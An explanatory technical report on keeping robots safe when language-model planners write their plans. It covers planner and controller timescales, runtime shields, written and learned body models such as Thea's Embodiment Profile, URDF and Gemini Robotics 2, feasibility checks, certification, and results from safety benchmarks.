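# Safety certification and runtime shields for robots executing AI-generated plans

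## How an instruction becomes robot motion, and where it can be stopped

Runtime shields and safety certification are two ways to limit the harm a robot can do when an AI model writes its plans. A runtime shield checks proposed actions while the robot is working and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. Certification is a written finding by an outside body that a machine meets stated requirements. A conventional industrial robot repeats movements that an engineer programmed and checked beforehand. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) dates the joining of language-model planners to robot skills to 2022. Since then, users have been able to ask for tasks nobody programmed, and the resulting plan may read sensibly but be impossible or dangerous for the robot to carry out.

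Suppose that someone tells a mobile robot with two arms: "take the pan off the shelf and put it on the bench".

### From the sentence to the motors

The instruction goes first to the planner, the AI model that turns it into a plan. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which developers give the model a library of skills, which are bounded actions such as moving to a place or grabbing an object, and the model arranges them in sequence. For the pan, the plan might be to move to the shelf, grasp the pan, lift it, move to the bench, set it down and let go. Such a plan doesn't specify joint angles or forces.

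Another model usually carries out each step. In many recent systems it is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a short command directly into robot movements. The planner issues one command, and the VLA works on it until control returns to the planner. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, a Google DeepMind study by Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), tested different ways to decide when that should happen: a fixed timer, a detector that used the simulator's own data to judge whether the step had succeeded, and the planner's own estimate of how long the step would take. The detector did well throughout. The planner's estimates did worst, probably because a VLA's execution time varies too much to predict. The study recommends setting the timer to 4 to 8 seconds, because tasks of several steps ran out of time with much longer intervals, and shorter ones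 used more computing for little gain.

Below the planner, the timescale drops to tenths of a second. In *Helix*, a control system from the humanoid-robot company Figure, a large vision-language model interprets the scene 7 to 9 times a second and a much smaller network issues movement commands 200 times a second, according to *Leap-VLA* (2026). The two rates are closer in *NebulaVLA* (2026), which updates guidance about 10 times a second and actions about 20 times. In *HALO* (2026), where a humanoid and a person carry an object together, a planner lays out the route once at the start, a middle layer sends a motion command every 500 milliseconds, and a whole-body controller corrects balance every 20 milliseconds.

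The last stage works in milliseconds. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a newer system in which one network sets target joint positions 200 times a second, and another turns them into motor commands 1,000 times a second while handling balance and contact.

The boundaries between these stages vary by design, and some robots have no separate planner. But the difference in speed between stages matters for safety in nearly every design. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 5 millimetres between joint targets sent 200 times a second. It could travel 4 metres or more in the interval that Hu and colleagues recommend between calls to the planner. If the pan slips, or a person reaches into the hand's path, the planner will receive that information far too late.

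### What can go wrong on the way

The goal itself may be bad. If the pan is hot and the bench is wooden, a plan that does exactly what the user asked will scorch the bench or start a fire. Kim and colleagues list placing a hot pan on wood among the typical mistakes of language-model planners. Screening the user's words would not help much, because the words are harmless. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) give another example in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, where the instruction is to put down a knife because a child is nearby. The robot could satisfy this instruction by shutting the knife in a drawer or by laying it on the table, within the child's reach. The danger depends on which actions the model picks and on the state of the room.

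A sensible goal may still contain a step that this particular body cannot perform. The shelf may be too high, or the pan too heavy for an arm at full stretch. Engineers call the particular body that a model controls, with its joints, sensors, hands and tools, its embodiment. Chen and colleagues write down what it means for a step to be feasible. Let *a* be a proposed action, *b* the robot's current estimate of the situation and *e* the embodiment. The action is feasible if

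Γ_geo(*a*, *b*, *e*) ≤ 0, Γ_dyn(*a*, *b*, *e*) ≤ 0, Γ_safe(*a*, *b*, *e*) ≤ 0 and τ(*a*, *e*) ≤ τ_max.

The first term covers reach and a collision-free path, the second covers motion and motor limits, and the third covers any risk limits that the task and the place impose. A value above zero means the action breaks the limit. The last condition is that the action fits into the available time. Since *e* appears in all four, the same action, such as "lift the pan", can pass for one robot and fail for another. Evaluating these conditions requires a body model, which is a written or learned description of what a particular robot body can reach, carry, sense and do. It can be as simple as a file of joint ranges and maximum loads.

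The VLA may also fail at a step that the robot's body could perform. The worst performer Hu and colleagues tested was a small VLA fine-tuned on simulated demonstrations from the same environment used for the test. They suspect this training weakened its ability to follow slightly reworded commands.

The robot may also collide with something. Someone may walk between the shelf and the bench after the robot has set off, so that the plan is no longer correct. The arm may stray from its intended path, or the robot's estimate of its own position may drift. The fast layer also relies on an interpretation of the scene that may be a tenth of a second old or more. According to *Leap-VLA*, no earlier research on VLAs had studied how success depends on the age of that interpretation.

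Finally, a motor, sensor or cable can fail while the robot is holding the pan in the air. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires manufacturers to design control systems so that a fault in the hardware or the logic does not lead to a hazardous situation. They must also take care that nothing the machine is holding falls or flies off. Together, these requirements rule out cutting the power, the simplest reaction to a fault, for any gripper that needs power to keep its hold.

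A robot needs a safe state, a condition that it can enter and stay in without endangering anyone. The regulation provides for a stop after which the motors lose power, and for an operational stop that leaves the power on, provided that the control system monitors and maintains the standstill. Which state is safe can depend on what the robot is doing when the fault occurs. A robot holding a pan may be safest standing still under power with its fingers closed, but that may not be true if a person's arm is caught under the pan.

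The protective stop is a typical safety function, which the regulation defines as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. If the stop fails as someone leans in, that person may get hurt, whereas if the planner produces nothing, the pan stays on the shelf. Engineers therefore grade the reliability of safety functions in performance levels from a to e, but do not grade planners this way.

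### Before the robot moves, and while it moves

Kim and colleagues call the two obvious places to put a check the decision gate and the action gate. The decision gate examines a plan before the robot executes it, and can reject the plan, request another or ask the user what they meant. There is still time at this point to consider what the plan means, for example that the pan is hot and the bench is wooden. But approval covers only the situation at that moment. If another language model judges the plan, it can also make the same mistake as the planner. Kim and colleagues warn that even models from different makers may share training data and so miss the same danger.

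A shield belongs at the action gate, which works on commands while the robot runs. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield as a mechanism that uses knowledge of an underlying model to block or overrule an agent's unsafe actions. It formally defines a shield as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's choice, and returns the choice that the machine will execute. If the agent's choice is acceptable, the function returns it unchanged. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) also describes a variant that gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. The shield needs no information about how the agent's choice was produced, so a developer can replace the planner and keep the shield.

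At this speed a shield usually checks quantities such as distance, speed, force and joint angle, so it would let the robot set a hot pan down on the wood if it did so gently. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) is mainly about social uses of AI, but it describes a trade-off between how much a safeguard covers and how strongly it is enforced, which fits robots well.

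The two checks can also conflict. Kim and colleagues imagine a robot carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child comes in and moves towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and stop the robot while it is still holding the pan. They propose translating the heat into a larger minimum distance that the action gate can enforce, 1 metre from the child instead of the 0.3 metres needed just to avoid a collision. The robot would then slow down, keep its distance and put the pan down farther away. This is a thought experiment, and nobody has measured how well the approach works. It also assumes that the robot recognises both the child and the heat.

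### Test scores, proofs and certificates

Developers may call a robot "safe" because it did well in tests, because they have proved something about it, or because an outside body has certified it. None of these implies another.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 12,279 planning tasks and used a rule-based program to sort each model's plans into infeasible, feasible but unsafe, and feasible and safe. The program always gives the same plan the same label. The best planner of the 23 models, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, failed to produce a valid plan on only 0.4% of the benchmark's tasks but produced a dangerous one on about 28%.

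Even a rising safety score needs some care in reading. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of plans that are both workable and safe (S) is close to the share that work at all (F) multiplied by the share that avoid danger, workable or not (SI):

S ≈ F × SI.

F rose from 0.5% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 52.5% for one with 405 billion, while SI rose from 41.4% to 52.0%. By the formula, S rises from about 0.2% to about 27%, almost entirely because the larger model plans better. The larger model is only slightly more careful, so comparing the two on S alone would greatly overstate the difference in how careful they are.

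Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between judging and planning in *CAPSafe*. The best models recognised over 90% of unsafe single actions. On long household tasks, with an average of 12 hazards per scene, the best model finished safely 78.19% of the time and all the others less than 65%. Newer models may well do better on both benchmarks, since the ones tested date from 2025 or earlier, but the set-up would still be limited. Farag and colleagues gave the models a complete written description of every object and ran the plans in a text simulator, so the tests left out errors such as a camera misreading a scene or an arm dropping something. Combining other benchmarks would not easily fill this gap. Of the 64 that Chen and colleagues reviewed, only 5 explicitly assess whether a system can predict the effects of its actions, and 3 whether it can tell if an action worked.

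A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a property holds if the model of the robot and its surroundings is right. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate it with a delivery drone that flies over a grid of city blocks in wind that may push it off course. The shield allows only moves after which the drone can still avoid every building, whatever the wind in the model does next. Unlike a test score, this guarantee covers situations that no tester has tried. But they stress that it is always relative to the model, and that a shield cannot prevent a danger the model leaves out. For example, if the model contains positions and speeds but no temperatures, a proof that the robot's arm will never strike anyone can be correct, and someone can still burn a hand on a hot pan.

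Sensors and motors sometimes fail, so engineers often cannot guarantee safety absolutely and instead limit the probability of harm. Suppose the limit for a whole task is 10% and one available action carries a 10% chance of harm. Taking it once stays within the limit, but taking it twice raises the chance of harm to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. A shield that judges each action separately might approve it both times. Heck and colleagues show that common probabilistic shields fail to keep the overall limit for similar reasons. They also prove that any shield that enforces such a limit on every agent must interfere with some agents that would have kept to it anyway.

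*Conformity assessment*, from the international standards organisation ISO, defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO does not issue these certificates itself. A certificate depends on the written requirements, the evidence the certifier accepted, and the certifier's competence and independence. It can draw on tests and calculations, and it need not include a formal guarantee. It is also easy to overestimate what a certificate covers. If the requirements concern an arm's protective stop, the certificate covers that stop, and the certifier may never have assessed the planner that decides where the pan goes.

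### Hazard, risk and permitted use

The European Union's regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, and risk as a combination of how likely an injury is and how severe it would be. A heavy pan on a high shelf is a hazard, but the risk is small in an empty room and much larger if people work beneath the shelf.

In a risk assessment, the manufacturer defines the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any misuse that may result from predictable human behaviour. The manufacturer then identifies the hazards, estimates each risk and judges whether it needs reducing. To reduce a risk, the manufacturer must first design the hazard away or minimise it, for example by using a lighter arm. Protective measures such as a guard, sensor or stop come second, and warnings to users about what remains, such as a sticker, come last.

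Permitted use is the set of tasks, places, loads, people and software versions for which the evidence of safety satisfied whoever had to accept it. For the robot in the example, it might be handling cold pans of up to 3 kilograms in one kitchen, with trained staff and one version of the control software. Earlier robots mostly stayed within such limits because their programs contained no actions outside them. A planner that accepts ordinary language has no such built-in limit, and a user can ask it to "take the pan off the shelf" without mentioning the pan's weight or temperature. The regulation requires that the control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy never cause it to act beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer of such a robot must therefore find a way to restrict the planner to the permitted uses.

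## Checking a plan against a written description of the body

A general-purpose AI model has no information about the particular robot body that will carry out its plans unless someone supplies it, most simply in writing. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this with a short document called the Embodiment Profile, which the planner reads together with the user's instruction.

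The Thea system copies the design of coding agents, which are AI programs that write software by running a command, reading the result and trying again. Its planner is a vision-language model that can call the robot's skills as tools, one at a time. The software around the model, known as a harness, carries out the calls. After every attempt to handle an object, the harness uses another AI model, the evaluator, to judge from camera images whether the attempt worked.

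### What the Embodiment Profile contains

The Operational Envelope, one of the Profile's three sections, gives the size of the robot's footprint, the directions in which the base can move and turn, and the reachable workspace, meaning how far and how high the gripper can reach. A planner asked to fetch the pan could use these entries to work out that the gap beside the table is too narrow, or that the shelf is too high.

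The Perception Configuration lists the kinds of evidence the planner receives, such as colour images and distances to nearby obstacles, and the camera views it can request. If the list contains no heat sensor, the planner has to ask someone whether a pan is hot. The last section, Base-Relative Positions, records where the cameras are and where the grippers start, measured from the centre of the base. The planner needs this because "0.6 metres in front of the camera" is a different place for a camera on the head than for one on the chest.

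Developers write one profile for each robot. At deployment, the harness loads the robot's profile and keeps it in the planner's context for the whole session, but refreshes the images and obstacle distances before every decision. To move Thea to another robot, developers swap the profile and write new tools, but keep the rest of the system unchanged.

The Profile has no entry for payload, force or joint torque (turning force, measured in newton-metres, Nm). Those limits matter even for the Astribot S1, the robot in Thea's main tests. Astribot rates the arm for a continuous load of 5 kg with the arm held out horizontally, and gives maximum torques of 200 Nm at the shoulder, 66 Nm at the elbow and 18 Nm at the wrist. A developer could add these figures to the document, but the planner would then have to calculate the forces and torques itself.

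### Text the planner can ignore

The Profile is only text, so a planner can read that the shelf is out of reach and still call the grasping tool. Wang and colleagues put the rules they don't trust the model to follow into hooks, ordinary code that runs before or after a tool call and that the model cannot skip. The main safety hook is a small shield against collisions of the base. Before the base moves, the hook takes a fresh reading of the free space in four directions, blocks navigation if no direction is clear, and shortens any step that is too long for the space. Wang and colleagues describe no such hook for reach or load, and they list force limits and safety around people among the open problems.

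EIT-HAI's developers state in the notes to their public code, *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, that Thea is not a certified robot safety system. They add that emergency stops, actuator limits, collision avoidance and low-level motion control must stay independent of the model.

Some evidence suggests that enforcement makes a difference. *A Morphology-Invariant Symbolic Interface Enables Multi-Step Policy Transfer Across Robot Bodies* (2026) reports a test with 20 goals on two robots, where six of the goals needed sensors that the robot did not have. One planner used typed requirements to match the sensors a goal needed against those on the robot. It carried out the 14 feasible goals and refused the other six. An unconstrained language-model planner carried out the same 14 and refused none. Six infeasible goals is a very small sample, and the test covered only sensors. It also does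 not show how well a language model would do with something like the Embodiment Profile in its context.

### What the experiments with Thea found

The main tests used the Astribot S1, a two-armed humanoid on wheels, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the planner. In the easiest task, the robot had to put one object from a table into a basket. In a longer task, it had to put every object on the table into the basket, and in the hardest, it had to fetch a particular object from one table and deliver it to another. Each method had 20 trials on each basket task and 15 on the delivery task.

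Wang and colleagues compared Thea with three models that produce movements directly, each trained on 200 demonstrations per task. They also compared it with a system that writes and revises control programs and a planner based on SayCan, an older system, both of which had the same tools as Thea. Thea had the highest success rate on all three tasks. Its lead was small on the single-object task and grew as the tasks became longer.

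They attribute much of this lead to the evaluator, which lets the robot notice a failed grasp and try again. They tested the evaluator on 90 moments from recordings of three robots: the Astribot S1, the two-armed AgileX Cobot Magic and the humanoid Unitree G1. It judged 93.3% of the moments correctly. Its only errors were judging 6.7% of the failed attempts and 13.3% of the unfinished ones to be successes.

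A short calculation shows how much retrying can help. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at a step succeeds, α the evaluator's accuracy, and *k* the maximum number of attempts. The harness retries when the evaluator rejects a real success or recognises a real failure, which happens with probability *r* = *p*(1 − α) + (1 − *p*)α. The chance that the step really succeeds is then

*p*α(1 − *r*^*k*) / (1 − *r*).

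With *p* = 0.8, α = 0.93 and *k* = 5, this comes to about 98% for one step and 91% for a five-step task. Without retries, the same task would succeed 33% of the time.

But the formula also shows why retrying cannot replace a body model. If the pan is too heavy for the arm, *p* is zero, and the formula gives zero for any number of attempts. The evaluator might also accept a failed attempt. If it wrongly accepts 7% of failures and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of five failed attempts is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. The planner would then continue as though the robot were holding the pan.

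None of these experiments isolates the Profile's contribution, because none ran Thea without it or with the wrong robot's profile, and the comparisons between methods all used the same body. The other two robots appear in the evaluator test and in demonstrations, which show that the same harness can run on three bodies but not how reliably. One log from the Astribot S1, however, shows the kind of reasoning the Profile is meant to support. After a user chose orange juice, the planner moved the base 0.45 metres to the left and 0.28 metres forward to bring the bottle within the gripper's range before calling the pick-up tool.

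### Older description files

Robots had machine-readable descriptions long before language models wrote their plans. The most common format is the Unified Robot Description Format (URDF), which appeared in 2009 with the open-source Robot Operating System (ROS), according to the user survey *Understanding URDF* (2023). A URDF file describes a robot as a tree of links (rigid parts) connected by joints. It can record each link's mass, mass distribution and shape, and each joint's type, axis and limits on position, speed and effort (force or torque).

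The file can therefore hold numbers that the Embodiment Profile lacks, but it also has gaps. ROS's *XML Robot Description Format (URDF)* explains that the format cannot represent flexible parts, or parallel robots, in which several chains of links meet again at the same part. Version 1.2 added limits on acceleration, deceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). If a file gives no acceleration limit, ROS sets it to infinity, so a program that relies on the file will treat acceleration as unlimited.

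A URDF file also has no standard way to record what the parts are for. A person may guess that "L_arm_j1" is a joint in the left arm, but the format does not require helpful names, and one camera can appear as several links. Dussard and Sarthou (2026), in *Extracting Semantics*, note that older extensions add this information but require a lot of manual annotation.

In *EMOS* (2024), a language model reads the outline of a URDF file and writes a "robot resume" that summarises how the robot can move, sense and handle objects. The numbers in the resume come from ordinary geometric calculation. The resume is quite close to the Embodiment Profile, except that software generates it.

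Dussard, Clodic and Sarthou (2026) object in *Taxonomy-Agnostic Neurosymbolic Grounding of Robot Kinematics* that a free-text summary loses the connection between an ability and the parts that provide it, so software cannot check a component's limits or follow a change to the hardware. The same objection applies to the Embodiment Profile, which doesn't link the reach entry to the gripper that makes the reach possible. They also warn that language models often get a robot's structure wrong when given the whole file in one prompt.

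Their own program works through the file in stages. It has a language model identify the sensors, then the grippers, then the wheels or legs, and finally the arms and other body parts. It removes each group from the file's outline before moving on. It repeats each question several times and takes the majority answer. On the arm of a PR2, an older research robot, the model recognised two fingers and a tool point attached to the same palm, and classified the group as a two-finger gripper. The program strips out masses and shapes before it starts, so its output can supplement the original file but not replace it.

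### SayCan's learned estimates

In 2022, Google's SayCan instead learned what the robot could do. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), it combined a language model's judgement of which skill was relevant with a learned estimate of whether that skill was feasible. Suppose the language model scores "lift the pan" 0.6 and "move to the shelf" 0.3, but the robot is across the room, with an estimated 10% chance of lifting the pan and a 90% chance of reaching the shelf. Multiplying each score by the matching probability gives 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot drives to the shelf first.

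This avoids writing a body model by hand, but a low estimate does not show whether the pan is too far away, too heavy or hidden from view. The estimate is also only a weight, so if every option is bad, the robot still chooses the best of them unless the developer adds a threshold. Wang and colleagues also point out that SayCan did not check whether the skill had worked.

### Three conditions for success

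Huerkamp, Dech and Beetz (2026), in *The Law of Task-Achieving Body Motion*, set out what a program should establish before it accepts a movement as a solution to a task. Their "law" is a definition of success in the form of a logical rule, with three conditions:

- *SatisfiesRequest*: the final state of the world is what the user asked for.
- *Causes*: the movement would produce that state, according to a stated model of the physics.
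- *CanPerform*: this robot can make the movement within its joint limits and without hitting itself.

If all three hold, the robot can achieve the task:

*SatisfiesRequest* ∧ *Causes* ∧ *CanPerform* ⇒ *CanAchieve*.

Each condition can catch failures that the others miss. A robot told to open a drawer may open the oven instead, which is a possible movement with a real effect but not the requested one. It may choose the correct goal and move its arm as intended, but fail because a latch holds the drawer shut. Or the required movement may be beyond this particular arm's reach. The first failure calls for correcting the goal, the second for releasing the latch, and the third for using another robot. A single feasibility score would not show which remedy to try.

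The guarantee holds only within a scope that Huerkamp and colleagues define as a set of tasks, environments and robots, together with a physics model and the range of values for which they trust it. If a measured value falls outside that range, the program reports that the case is out of scope and gives no verdict. The guarantee doesn't depend on whether the movement came from a VLA, a conventional motion planner or a recording of a person. But the program needs a movement to check, so it can be used only at a later stage than the Embodiment Profile, which a planner can use while its plan is still in words.

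Huerkamp and colleagues' definition of a task includes a set of forbidden movements, but none of the rule's three conditions covers that set. A robot could sweep a glass off the counter on its way to the drawer and still meet all three, provided the drawer ended up open and the request did not mention the glass.

They tested the rule on models of two kitchens, one with 27 doors and drawers and the other with 17, all closed at the start. For each door or drawer, the program calculated how the handle would have to move, then searched for a whole-body motion that would bring a gripper to the handle and follow that path. It counted a door or drawer as open once it reached 90% of its range. The PR2 and another two-armed robot, the TIAGo++, could each open 22 of the 27 in the larger kitchen and 16 of the 17 in the smaller one. The Stretch, whose single arm extends in a straight line, could open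 19 and 15. It could not follow an oven door that swings downwards, although the PR2 could.

Some of the failures may be false alarms. The program placed the robot at one fixed position and turned it towards the goal, so a different position or a better search might have worked. The successes are also uncertain, because the physics model covered only geometry and limits on joint movement. It left out force, so it treated a heavily loaded drawer as no harder to open than an empty one. Huerkamp and colleagues show the PR2 opening a drawer in a real kitchen, but they did not compare the program's results with a series of real attempts.

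### A point within reach but too far to hold a load

An illustrative example shows what a check can miss if it ignores forces. An arm has an upper link of 0.4 metres and a forearm of 0.3 metres, so it can reach 0.7 metres from the shoulder. It has to hold a 2 kg pan still at a horizontal distance of 0.65 metres from the shoulder. The reachable workspace in a profile would include that point, so a geometric check would pass it with 5 centimetres to spare.

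The torque that the pan puts on the shoulder is its mass times gravity times the horizontal distance:

2 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.65 m ≈ 12.8 Nm.

The arm's own weight adds, say, 5 Nm, for a total of 17.8 Nm. If the shoulder motor can hold only 15 Nm, the arm will sag or the motor will shut down. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, Γ_geo is negative but Γ_dyn is positive, because the torque is 2.8 Nm over the limit.

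Holding the pan closer solves the problem. The limit leaves 10 Nm for the load, so the pan can be at most about 10 / (2 × 9.81) = 0.51 metres from the shoulder. If the robot drives 0.2 metres towards the shelf and bends its elbow, the distance falls to 0.45 metres and the load's torque to 8.8 Nm. The total is then 13.8 Nm, without counting the slight reduction that bending the arm usually brings.

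That leaves a margin of 1.2 Nm for movement. Accelerating the pan upwards at 2 m/s² adds 2 × 2 × 0.45 = 1.8 Nm for the pan alone, which exceeds the torque limit again. The robot has to lift slowly or move even closer. The planner can choose where to park the base, but the acceleration limit has to be passed to the arm's controller.

A URDF file with correct masses and effort limits contains everything a program needs for this calculation except the mass of the pan. The answer itself is not in the file, because the load an arm can carry depends on where the arm holds it.

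### When the description is no longer true

A correct body model can become wrong when the robot or its load changes. At 0.45 metres, the arm in the example needs 13.8 Nm to hold the pan, and its limit is 15 Nm. If wear lowers that limit by 10%, to 13.5 Nm, the arm can no longer hold the pan there. A new gripper that weighs half a kilogram more raises the requirement to 16 Nm, and if it is also longer, the model's reach entry is wrong as well. If the pan contains a litre of water that the planner didn't know about, the load is 3 kg and the required torque is 18.2 Nm.

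A tool change happens at a definite moment, so someone can update the description then. Thea keeps the same profile throughout a session, so after a mid-session swap the planner would keep using the old figures until somebody replaced the document. Wear builds up gradually, with no definite point for an update, and the load can change with every object.

The robot can measure the load, much as a kitchen scale subtracts the weight of the bowl. It holds the arm in the same position first empty and then loaded, and records the shoulder torque τ each time. At a distance *d* from the shoulder, the mass is

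*m* = (τ_loaded − τ_empty) / (*g* × *d*).

The robot should make this check with its arm drawn in. At 0.2 metres, the pan and water add only 5.9 Nm, so the total stays below 11 Nm and the robot can detect the extra kilogram without overloading the shoulder. If the empty arm needs more torque for the same slow movement than it did a month ago, friction has probably increased. A drifting torque sensor could produce the same reading, so an engineer would want a second measurement before changing the model.

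A more general signal that a model needs correcting, suggested by Huerkamp and colleagues, is a movement that works when the model predicts it will fail. Their example is a drawer that springs open when pushed, a mechanism missing from their physics model. They propose that the program could learn the mechanism from the observation and add it to the model, but they have not built this. The opposite mismatch, a lift that fails when the model predicts it will work, could also be a sign of a worn motor or a full pan.

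Thea already learns from failures, but it stores the lessons in its tool descriptions rather than in the Profile. At the end of a task, a model writes down what it has learned about each tool, for example that the robot should move forward before retrying if a drawer hasn't opened. The harness then adds a summary to that tool's description. After several failed lifts, the grasping tool's description could include a warning against long reaches while the Profile still lists the same points as reachable.

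A wrong correction can also be dangerous. If a faulty sensor leads the software to set the arm's limit too low, the robot refuses some pans it could have carried, but if the limit is set too high, the robot may drop one. It therefore makes sense to let the software lower a limit automatically but require a person to approve any increase.

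## Gemini Robotics 2 in several bodies

A body model can also be learned from examples. In Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, the weights of a neural network hold what the system has learned about how a body moves. An engineer can't look up how much an arm can lift in the weights, as one could in a written description. But one network can run very different robots, and developers can adapt it to a new robot within hours.

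*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces three models. Gemini Robotics 2 is a VLA that can control a humanoid's legs and fingers as well as its arms, whereas its predecessors moved only the upper body. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot without an internet connection. Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning") is the planner.

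### The planner and the model that moves the body

Developers give ER 2 tools, which can include a VLA, a navigation program or a web search. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), the model calls these tools as it needs them, much as Thea's planner does. It also tracks the task's progress from continuous video, whereas Thea uses a separate evaluator for this. Since the VLA produces the movements, ER 2 can direct very different bodies. In one demonstration, it fetched a snack with Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, by calling Spot's own movement functions.

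ER 2 tracks time too coarsely to control the movements itself. In Google's tests, it assigned video frames to the correct one of five progress bands, such as 20–40% complete, 57.4% of the time. When it had to identify the moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by an average of 0.96 seconds.

The planner's scores also depend on what carries out its commands. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a review on the site of a customer-service software company, reports three scores from Google's charts. The same planner, ER 2, scored 74.0% when a person operated the robot remotely on its instructions, 60.0% when it directed a VLA on a real robot, and 42.9% when it directed a VLA in simulation. A human operator can probably fill in what a vague command leaves out, and can recover from a bad grasp without being told.

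### Motion transfer

Moving a skill to another body is difficult because each body needs different numbers to describe the same movement. A two-fingered gripper may need only one number to close, while the SharpaWave hand that Google used on a humanoid has 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. Arms also differ in length and joint arrangement, so the joint angles that bring one robot's hand to the pan would put another's in the wrong place.

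Google's answer, called motion transfer, first appeared in Gemini Robotics 1.5 in September 2025. The training data came from several robots, including ALOHA 2 (a two-armed tabletop research robot), a pair of Franka arms and Apollo, a humanoid from Apptronik. Google combined a new network architecture with a training mechanism intended to give the model one shared understanding of motion and physics rather than a separate one for each robot. The model might learn that reaching for a handle and closing around it is the same action whichever joints perform it. It could control all three robots without further training for any of them.

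Google DeepMind (2025) tested transfer on tasks that only one of the robots had performed in the training data. It reported that tasks shown only on ALOHA 2 also worked on Apollo and the Franka arms, and vice versa. This is good evidence that a skill can transfer between robots. But the model had already learned to control each robot through other tasks, so the test did not cover a new task on an unfamiliar robot.

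A movement can also become more dangerous when it transfers to a heavier robot. At the same speed, an arm five times as heavy carries five times the kinetic energy. A quick sweep from a light tabletop robot would only bump someone, but the same sweep from a humanoid could injure them.

### One set of weights on three combinations of body and hand

For the 2026 release, Google tested a single checkpoint, meaning one saved set of weights, on three combinations of body and hand. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists them as the Apollo 2 humanoid with Inspire hands, the same humanoid with SharpaWave hands, and the two-armed Franka Duo with a Robotiq gripper. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* and Utomo give the same success rates from Google's tests:

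| Body and hand | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Close a ziplock bag | 40% |
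| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, Robotiq gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Franka Duo, Robotiq gripper | Sort varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo, Robotiq gripper | General pick and place | 74.2% |

None of the eleven tasks was tested on more than one body, so the table can't show how much changing the body affects performance. Utomo concludes that the hand's extra joints made fine work worse, because the gripper did well at insertion and the hand did badly with the ziplock bag. But nobody has reported a result for the gripper with the bag. The clearest comparisons are between tasks done by the same body. The hand unscrewed a bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in 36% of the time, perhaps because screwing in requires keeping the bulb aligned while turning it.

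The figures are probably also rough. All five SharpaWave rates are multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 attempts per task. If the robot screwed in the bulb in 9 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 55%.

Success rates also don't show how often a robot did something dangerous while doing a task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports results from *SafeVLA-Bench*, which checks simulated robot runs against safety rules. Tabletop VLAs that succeeded more than 90% of the time were still unsafe in 18–28% of runs. In a simulated kitchen, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

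### Adapting to a new body

On-Device 2 is the harder test because its developers tried it on robots not included in its main training. Parada writes that the model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot's shape, sensors and joints are very different.

The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), shows that success rates rose as the developers added hours of data for each task. The rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on SO101, a low-cost open-source arm, and from 24.4% to 75.6% on a robot made by Dexmate. With the same data, the previous version reached 6.7% and 33.3%, respectively, so the newer model learns to control a new body much faster.

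The model still failed at almost half of its attempts on SO101 and about a quarter on Dexmate. The curves don't distinguish harmless failures, such as a hand closing on air, from dangerous ones, such as a pan dropped on someone's foot. Training on examples also makes the model harder to correct than a written description. If a workshop replaces a gripper, an engineer can change one line of a description file, but the model's weights have no equivalent line to edit. The developers have to collect new examples or rely on the model to work with the new gripper without them. The card lists the VLA's inputs as text, images and readings of the robot's own position and movement, none of which directly shows the maximum load a new wrist can carry.

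### Google's safety benchmarks

Google's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether AI models understand physical danger. For ASIMOV-2.0, from 2025, Google used generative models to turn written operating limits and accounts of real injuries into realistic images and videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. It tested whether leading models could recognise the risk, reason about it and intervene in time.

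One part of the benchmark tests whether the model respects the limits of a particular robot, which are stated in the system instructions, much like the Embodiment Profile in Thea. The developers also trained models to reason about such limits before answering. This gave the best results on this part of the benchmark and produced written reasoning that people could inspect.

Hansen and Xu report large gains for ER 2 in following safety instructions of this kind. The figures that Utomo copied from Google's chart compare it with its predecessor, ER 1.6, and two general-purpose models:

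| Test | ER 1.6 | ER 2 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following safety instructions | 47.2% | 97.9% | 95.9% | 91.4% |
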